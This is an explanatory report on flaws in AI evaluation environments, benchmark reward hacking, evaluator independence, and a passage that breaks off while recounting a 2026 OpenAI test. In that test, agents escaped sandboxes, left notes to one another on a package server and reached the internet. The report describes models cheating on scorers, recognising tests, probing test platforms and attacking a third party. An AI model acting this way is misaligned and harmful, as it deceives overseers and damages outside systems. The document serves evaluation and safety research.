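# Failures of AI evaluation environments and the case for mandatory, independent model testing

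## How AI models are tested, and what can go wrong with the test

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it, and they rely on the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Early evaluations of language models resembled written exams, in which a program compared each answer with a key. Current models often work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by running commands and using software tools. An agent needs somewhere to act, so testers build an evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, tools, network rules, tasks and scorer used in the test.

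Like other engineered systems, these environments break. Some contain impossible tasks, or scorers that reward cheating. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also acted against real systems or people outside the test, which turned a technical nuisance into a matter for governments.

### One test from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, on a target machine and asks the agent to break in and retrieve it. The task consists of that instruction and a criterion for success. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a paper on the architecture of test environments, notes that testers often state the goal and deliberately leave the method open. This makes sense because finding a method is the skill they want to measure.

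A language model by itself produces only text. A program called an agent harness, or scaffold, turns that text into commands and returns the results to the model. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A poorly designed harness can lower a good model's score.

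The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that when a model uses a tool, for instance to write code, the institute executes that action in a sandbox for this reason. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) sets a stricter standard than isolation alone, requiring that people also be able to monitor the agent, intervene, and keep evidence of what happened.

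The sandbox contains the agent's tools, which here might be a command line and a few security programs. Network rules determine which other machines the agent can reach. For this task, they should allow only the target machine. Some testers deliberately allow more. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and it revisits that choice in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

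When the run begins, the agent examines the target and tries one weakness after another, while the harness records its reasoning, its commands and their results in a transcript. Eventually the agent submits a string, and the scorer, which can be a few lines of code, compares it with the flag. Scoring a research report or a customer conversation may require a second model or a human expert, which costs more and needs calibration. Anthropic's guide recommends code where possible, although code tends to reject valid answers that its writer did not foresee. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

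Agents vary from run to run, so testers repeat the task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. An agent with *p* = 0.75 has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three successes. For a dangerous ability, the chance of at least one success probably matters more, since an attacker can usually try again. These formulas don't hold if one attempt affects another, which can easily happen. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

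The last step is reporting a score, which also involves judgement. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their day), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

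Capture-the-flag tasks are also rather artificial. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the institute moved from adapting public tasks to building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. The older tasks were too simple and left out the defenders who would be watching a real network. Ranges test a model under conditions closer to a real attack, but they have many more parts that someone has to configure correctly.

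### Why testers switch safeguards off

A released model normally refuses to help with an attack, and filters around it may also block the request. If either happens during a test, the model scores zero, just like a model that does not know how to break into the target machine, and the tester does not learn what would happen if someone got past the safeguards. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an older checklist for AI companies, therefore recommends testing a "helpful-only" model with no safeguards active while it runs. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without its guardrails.

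This makes sense as measurement, but it removes a layer of protection when the tester does not yet know how capable the model is. In ordinary use, a model that starts to access someone else's server may stop on its own. During the test it may not, so containment depends on the sandbox. Siddik (2026) states in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the evaluation environment is itself part of the security boundary.

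Written instructions are a poor substitute for that boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance aimed partly at tests with reduced or disabled safeguards, warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit permissions, issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

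Lu proposes letting testers relax controls inside the sandbox, or even invite the agent to try to leave it, provided that an independently enforced outer boundary still protects real systems. Someone must then check that the boundary works. In Lu's example, the tester attempts to connect from the sandbox to the public internet, and a separate verifier examines an independently collected record of network traffic to see whether the control blocked the attempt. This check is much easier than understanding the agent, because a firewall can block internet access without analyzing the agent's plans. Lu therefore argues that conventional controls can help constrain capable systems, but grants that this reasoning does not apply to every safety property.

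Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, is less hopeful. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chan doubts that anyone can easily build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. Lu's check finds a connection that somebody left open, but it is little help against the problem that worries Chan, which is a model that finds a way through a closed one.

### Validity failures and containment failures

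A validity failure is a fault that makes a test give a false result about the model. Many of these faults are very small. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of agent tasks. A researcher at Anthropic looked into the failures and found that the scorer had rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs the score was 95%, though part of the gain came from Anthropic's switch to a less constrained harness. METR found a similar fault in its own time-horizon suite. Some tasks instructed agents to reach a stated threshold, but the scorer required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost points to models that ignored them.

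A task is broken if no agent can solve it as intended, or if the scorer marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a capable model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most often at fault. The remedy is tedious, since people must read transcripts and write a reference solution to prove that the task is solvable.

Errors in the model's favour are harder to notice, because people rarely question a good score. One such error is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the task was meant to measure. Repairing the scorer does not fix a related problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated, so testers must guess how a model that has detected a test would behave elsewhere.

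A containment failure is a fault that lets a model under test affect systems outside the test. A wrong score misleads those who rely on it, whereas an escaped agent can harm organisations that, in Lu's words, "neither train, evaluate nor host the model". A containment failure is also harder to reverse than a wrong score. Programs that the agent launched or jobs that it scheduled may still run after it is stopped, and stopping it may not undo changes it has made to another organisation's system.

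One kind of failure can lead to the other. In the capture-the-flag task, for example, a setup script might fail, leaving no flag on the target machine. Ordinary software would stop when it could not find the file, but an agent makes a new plan. It searches the target more thoroughly, tries other tools and, if it still finds nothing, may turn to whatever else it can reach. Lu makes the general point that if the intended route cannot solve the task, another service or the real internet may become useful for reaching the goal.

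If the network rules hold, an agent searching for a flag that does not exist runs out of time and scores zero, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. If somebody left a connection to the internet open, the agent may find a real company's server and attack it in search of the flag. That attack requires both a missing flag and an open connection. The connection could stay open through hundreds of runs without causing harm, because an agent that can find the flag where it should be has little reason to look further. A broken task is therefore a safety problem too, at least in hacking tests, and a clean record on solvable tasks is weak evidence that the sandbox is sealed. An open connection can also make the test result invalid, because the score of an agent that finds the answer online does not measure its ability to break into the target.

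### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They choose the tests, pay for them and decide what to release. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations summary of a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that many safety assessments come from the companies that build the technology.

AI companies also hire contractors. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, using serious unpublished vulnerabilities that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. When Canal pointed out this difficulty, one frontier company replied that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. The cost of building a test can therefore lead to weaker containment.

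A much larger contract followed in September 2026, when Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each side over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly but maintains that pooled or government money would be better. The evaluator is also a major customer, since Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product (Stanciuc, 2026).

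Non-profit evaluators have tried to avoid taking money from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, *METR*, does not accept gifts made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR still depends on the companies for the model access and computing credit it needs to test unreleased models. The companies also have some control over what it publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, but the company can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

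Government institutes spend public money and, according to the AI Security Institute, can bring in national-security expertise that private evaluators lack. Their test environments can still have flaws. In 2026, the institute had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

A third-party evaluator is any organisation other than the developer. Its testing is independent only if its selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on the developer, though people in this field use "third-party" and "independent" almost interchangeably. Accenture is a third-party evaluator at Anthropic, but it is not independent in this sense because Anthropic selected it and pays it. METR comes closer to meeting the condition on pay, but only partly meets the one on publishing. Anthropic's *An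 update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses a narrower definition of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. This second problem seems more serious, because it would remain even if the evaluator's staff had no ties to the company. Chan, an insider, made the same point when he told Axios that evaluators who depend on voluntary access have to stay on the companies' "good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence; some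 testers now get days where they once had weeks. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

Lab-neutral evaluation also requires that a body no developer controls run the same tests, on the same terms, for every developer. An evaluator can be entirely independent of one company and still not meet this standard. No outside body can guarantee equal terms, whoever pays its staff, as long as each developer decides how much access to grant and for how long.

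### Testing a model and inspecting its test environment

An outside evaluator usually receives access to a model, runs its own tasks in its own environment and reports what the model did. Someone inspecting an evaluation environment instead examines the developer's tasks, scorer, network rules and transcripts to check whether the scores mean what the developer says they mean and whether an agent could have escaped the environment. An evaluator with access only to the model can check neither. Testing more models would not have exposed the faulty thresholds in METR's suite; someone had to compare the instructions with the scorer to find them.

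Testing a finished model shortly before release can also be too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued after the OpenAI incident that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported.

Several evaluators now want to examine earlier stages of a model's development. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes a proposal from Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI. Evaluators would compare saved versions of a model from different points in its training to see when a worrying behaviour appeared. They would also inspect the environments that reward the model during training, and read transcripts and evaluation logs to check the company's claims about its tests. Developers normally keep this material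 private. Evaluators with an employee's access might see it, but Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what information they should have or how they should report their findings.

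## Agent benchmarks with faulty tasks and scorers

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scorer that researchers share to compare models. Anyone can inspect it, unlike a developer's own test environments. In 2026, several groups audited the best-known agent benchmarks and found impossible tasks, which lowered scores, and lenient scorers, which raised them.

### Tasks that no agent can pass

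SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. The agent writes a repair, and the scorer runs a set of tests on the repaired program. Human reviewers had already vetted these tasks, but OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task in the audit. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the code and so rejected other repairs that worked.

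OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort a company's safety case as well as its research priorities. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an outside auditor who checked the full set estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests required class names that an agent could only have guessed or memorised. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and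 got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed tasks by copying the fixes from the projects' version histories.

Expert review evidently misses many defects, and language models can supplement it cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used them to audit two benchmarks that experts had already reviewed, and found many more defects. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, although an expert still had to confirm what the models flagged. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied an audit of this kind to 168 benchmarks. It flagged more than a quarter of their tasks, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), which compares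 the year's audits. The audit found more problems when the model could examine what happened in actual runs than when it only read the task files.

That difference makes sense, because some faults appear only when the task runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by the maintainers of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, examines 28 defective tasks. Some hit the benchmark's memory or disk limits. The maintainers now require that a known correct solution run reliably within those limits. They also argue for continuous upkeep, partly because a task that relies on a live online service can become harder or easier after an audit.

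*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a fault in a simulated medical-records system. When the agent enters something in a patient's record, the system reports success but changes nothing, and the scorer looks only at the agent's message. An agent that checked the record would presumably find its entry missing and try again, for no benefit.

### Scorers that accept unsolved work

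In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as software that someone will attack. Their auditing program, BenchJack, takes a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, including where the scorer runs and which of its inputs the tested model could influence. It then searches for known kinds of flaw and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure to see what score it gets. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test.

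The team ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. It found 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack passed fewer than 90% of tasks because its tasks are more varied. These scores measure how exposed a benchmark is, not how often models cheat, since BenchJack reads the scorer's code in advance and searches for ways around it.

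Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The remedies below follow their checklist for benchmark designers.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent shares an environment with the scorer and can alter it | Score the work in a separate environment |
| Answers within reach | The agent can open a file or web page that contains the solution | Keep solutions out of the agent's environment |
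| Running the agent's text as code | The scorer executes something the agent wrote | Treat answers as data in a fixed format |
| Suggestible model judge | Instructions inside an answer sway the model that grades it | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check with fixed rules |
| Loose text matching | An answer passes because it happens to contain the right string | Require an exact or nearly exact match |
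| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks the wrong thing, or its own crash does not count as a failure | Confirm that an empty answer scores zero |
| Unverified reports | The scorer accepts a test result that the agent could have written | Recompute the result outside the agent's reach |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that it doesn't need | Grant only what each task requires |

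Most of the flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark, and those that affected the entire benchmark caused nearly all the damage. The worst were usually poor isolation and unverified reports. A designer could fix dozens of single-task bugs and barely change the share of tasks an attacker can pass. The full checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups, the last of which calls for designers to attack their own benchmark before releasing it.

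Repair had mixed results. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, stopping nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, the share of tasks it could pass had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign, because no patch can protect a scorer that runs where the agent has control. On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further attack. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, so they may well have shared blind spots.

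Attackers are less successful when they cannot read the scorer's code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested three frontier models on 1,860 terminal tasks, telling them to find shortcuts but not showing them the scorers. The models passed 409 of the tasks (22%) by cheating. A model judge identified the cheats, and human reviewers found no false positives in the first 49 affected environments. Hiding the scorer thus seems to give some protection, but benchmark maintainers often publish their scorers, and a model may have seen them in training.

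### How often models cheat without encouragement

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often models cheat when nobody suggests it and an honest solution exists. Its multi-step jobs involve processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each job contains natural shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading the answer from a file meant for the scorer. Thaman recorded correctness and cheating separately, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest. In one such run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file but instead copied the answers from an index it found nearby.

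Thaman tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, from four companies. On the standard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most often, in 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in only 0.6%. The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but R1-Zero learned mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Thaman considers the difference in their cheating rates strong evidence that heavy reinforcement learning goes with more cheating, but grants that their training differed in other ways.

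Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that chance explains a rise in every model. The absence of cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on hard ones.

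Impossible tasks are the extreme case, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. *Background*, from the US standards agency NIST, cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, also contained unsolvable tasks.

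Thaman reduced cheating from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% with fairly simple precautions: restricting access to files, protecting the ones that affect scoring, enforcing strict output formats and verifying intermediate steps. The success rate stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after), which suggests that tighter controls need not stop models from showing what they can do. The precautions remove opportunities to cheat but probably leave the model as willing to cheat as before. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler methods.

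*BenchShield* (2026), a study of more than 31,000 public agent runs, found at least one episode of reward hacking in 69% of the transcripts that received a verdict, typically after the agent had begun with legitimate work. This figure is much higher than Thaman's, but the two are hard to compare. The transcripts with verdicts may not be typical of all 31,000, and an episode of reward hacking did not necessarily earn the agent a pass, so the figure does not show that agents pass two-thirds of all tests by cheating.

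### How two faults can hide each other

People sometimes confuse impossible tasks with lenient scorers. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that wrong repairs can pass, but OpenAI mainly reported that correct repairs fail. When a benchmark has both faults, the errors can offset each other and make its score look reasonable.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, 20 are unsolvable. An agent solves 90 tasks honestly and passes 15 more by cheating, none of which it could have solved otherwise. Its reported score is 105 out of 200, or 52.5%, but its true success rate on the solvable tasks is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Without cheating, it would have scored 90 out of 200, or 45%.

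The reported score is only 2.5 points too high because the faults partly cancel out. For *N* tasks with *b* unsolvable ones, *h* honest passes and *c* dishonest passes, the reported score is (*h* + *c*)/*N* and the true rate is *h*/(*N* − *b*). They are equal when *c* = *hb*/(*N* − *b*), which is 10 in this example, so an agent with ten dishonest passes would get an accurate score even though the benchmark gives wrong results on 30 tasks.

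Fixing only one fault can make the score less accurate. If the testers stop the cheating but keep the unsolvable tasks, the score drops to 45%, which is 5 points too low. If they remove the unsolvable tasks but not the cheating, it can rise as high as 105 out of 180, or 58.3%, depending on where the agent cheated. Comparisons between models are distorted more. An agent of the same ability that did not cheat would score 45% on the original benchmark, 7.5 points below the one that did. NIST also points out that loopholes unfairly penalise models that solve tasks as the tester intended.

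The total score doesn't show any of this. Someone has to check whether each task has a solution and how the agent passed it.

### The same faults in training

Developers also train agents in environments of this kind. The model learns from the score, so a faulty scorer affects its training as well as misreporting what it can do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, some built in-house and some public. They checked the latest transcripts for problems every one to three days, and by the end they had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

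The most common fault, found in 60 repositories, was that the agent received some form of the solution, often through feedback or an error message. Thirty-four repositories had broken tasks or marked answers wrongly, and 16 gave much of the credit for a single fixed response. In one of these 16, an agent that declared an error every time earned 75% of the best honest score. The categories overlap, so the counts cannot be added.

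Crashes and similar failures ended sessions early in 49 repositories. A team that knows a session crashed can repeat it or leave it out. A crash does harm when the environment records it as a score of zero, because training then treats it as a genuine failure. Zarov and colleagues note that these false zeros are related to what the agent was doing, so they bias learning rather than just adding noise. For example, if a memory limit kills sessions in which agents build large programs, the model may learn to build small ones. Zarov and colleagues don't count false zeros separately, and some of the 49 repositories may have produced none. In an evaluation, a false zero has the same effect as a broken task.

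Repairs here had some of the problems that Wang and colleagues met. After the team removed solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched them from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In 23 repositories, the team also had to fix protective checks that blocked honest work or hid results. The transcripts also showed early signs of containment trouble. In 23 of 146 sessions of one capture-the-flag environment, agents probed the platform that ran the test, though the team found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

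### Finding faults by reading transcripts

Zarov and colleagues first found many of these faults by reading transcripts, not by reviewing code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read transcripts routinely. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent that passed actually did the task, or whether a failure was the fault of the agent or the environment. An agent can also take a dangerous step while completing a task legitimately, and a passing score won't reveal it.

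They propose four principles. Evaluators should first decide what they want to learn, since a search for rare disasters must above all avoid misses, while an estimate of how common something is must also avoid false alarms. They should then check that the records are complete enough to answer the question. If a model reads the transcripts, it needs a precise rubric, and people should check its labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric. Finally, evaluators should relate the labels to results, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs, for instance, has not inflated the score.

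Kirgis and colleagues' case study uses the airline tasks of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Model judges then read the transcripts without being shown the recorded result, and people checked the suspect tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that broke the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

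When the team removed these tasks, the average score of 13 agents, measured as the share of tasks that an agent passes five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These scores are equivalent to 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25. The removed tasks had therefore contributed almost nothing to the score, which is consistent with their being faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that all this reading would be necessary even with better benchmarks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut. The record of patched benchmarks supports this claim. Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that an unexpected solution is still a solution. They argue that a test should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test environment predicts very little.

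A stronger objection is that model judges are unreliable and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, which is plausible but not always true. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a test in which a model judge identified malicious code repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. The check by human readers is therefore essential.

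The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tried this method on its own evaluations in late 2025. CAISI defines cheating by what the tester intended, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it has done anything wrong. In the procedure described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each gives its findings a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. Staff then confirmed every case of successful cheating themselves.

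CAISI found few cases in which a model passed a task by unintended means. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, GPT-5 used a flag or walkthrough from the internet in three cases and o3 did so in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. The problem was more common on CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a specified weakness. On several of its 15 tasks, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic produced the required effect some other way.

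Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. CAISI ran some models more often than others and warns that its reviewers may have missed cases, so these counts are a poor basis for ranking models. They are also a year old. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five newer models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The institute treats its own counts as lower bounds.

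CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre changed its tests. Its coding tests now run offline, and its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote unclear rules; for example, it had never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. CAISI was surprised to learn from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while it had been allowing internet access, so scores under the same benchmark name had come from different tests.

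Reading transcripts reveals a fault only after an agent has run into it, so testers have to repeat the reading. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which testers trace each undeserved pass to the information that made it possible, repair the task, and judge new attempts by the same standard. Reading transcripts can also uncover containment failures, and Anthropic later scanned its transcripts in bulk to look for them.

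### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

Many of the worst flaws arise because the scorer has to run a program to grade it, and a program that runs beside the scorer can interfere with it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with privilege separation, a long-established security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Its framework, SplitBench, separates the agent's work, the running of tests and the judging of results.

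In one SplitBench example, the agent must extend a small programming language so that a certain expression returns the text "ace". When the agent finishes, SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment and copies only the changed project files into a fresh one. A small program there evaluates the expression and reports its value. A separate grader, which the agent's code cannot reach, compares that value with the expected answer. Falsely reporting that all the tests passed does not help the agent, because the grader checks the value itself. Each group of tests also runs in its own fresh environment, so one group cannot tamper with the next.

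Developers can convert existing benchmarks to the design. Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, at a median cost of about $10 each. The original and converted graders agreed on 98.7% of ordinary attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass the converted tasks without solving them, and gave it all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts (75%), and none of the successful attempts exploited a flaw in the framework itself. However, the researchers told the model not to try to escape its container, and its own safeguards stopped another 12 attempts.

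Separation cannot fix the flaws behind the 42 successful attempts. In 33 of these attempts, the task's own tests were too weak. One task was to count the tokens in a dataset, and its test checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file full of numbers. Houlamy and colleagues found tests this weak in at least 34 of the experiment's 180 tasks. Five more attempts passed with answers that were already public, and one exploited a mistake in the conversion.

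In the remaining three, the attacker produced the right outputs without building what the task asked for. SplitBench checks only the outputs, not how the agent produced them, so someone still has to read the transcript. It doesn't help with impossible tasks either, since a secure grader will still apply a test that no correct answer can pass.

SplitBench also depends on the container to confine the agent, and it cannot control what the agent does in online services the task allows. Agents at OpenAI got past both kinds of barrier in July 2026.

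## OpenAI's cyber evaluation and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to pass ExploitGym, a benchmark in which some tasks have no solution. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

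### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a useful attack. This takes separate skill, because a flaw may only make a program crash. The paper's 898 tasks use real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must build an attack that runs code with unauthorized privileges, then retrieve a flag to prove that the attack worked.

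In the version that Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe, a pass requires a correct flag and approval from a second agent, which reads the transcript and rejects attacks that used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit. In their tests, with safeguards off and a two-hour limit per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the most passes at 157, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 120.

Some tasks are impossible because the given flaw cannot support this kind of attack. The benchmark's creators did not intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance which flaws an attacker could use. According to METR, the creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible.

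### How OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. To install software, agents could request packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet. The agents shared it, and until early July many of them also used the same credential.

OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity and launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for days of work. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, normally with more safeguards.

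METR found that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and left out the review of transcripts. This may have inflated earlier scores. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but the tasks' creators consider at least 30% (269) impossible. If they are right, OpenAI's models must have obtained flags for at least 71 impossible tasks in some unintended way, though the creators' estimate could be too high.

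### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, but wrote a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed and left a note in the service asking for the file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, using the package service as a message board.

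By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly using information on the board. At about this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and detected some of the forbidden internet access.

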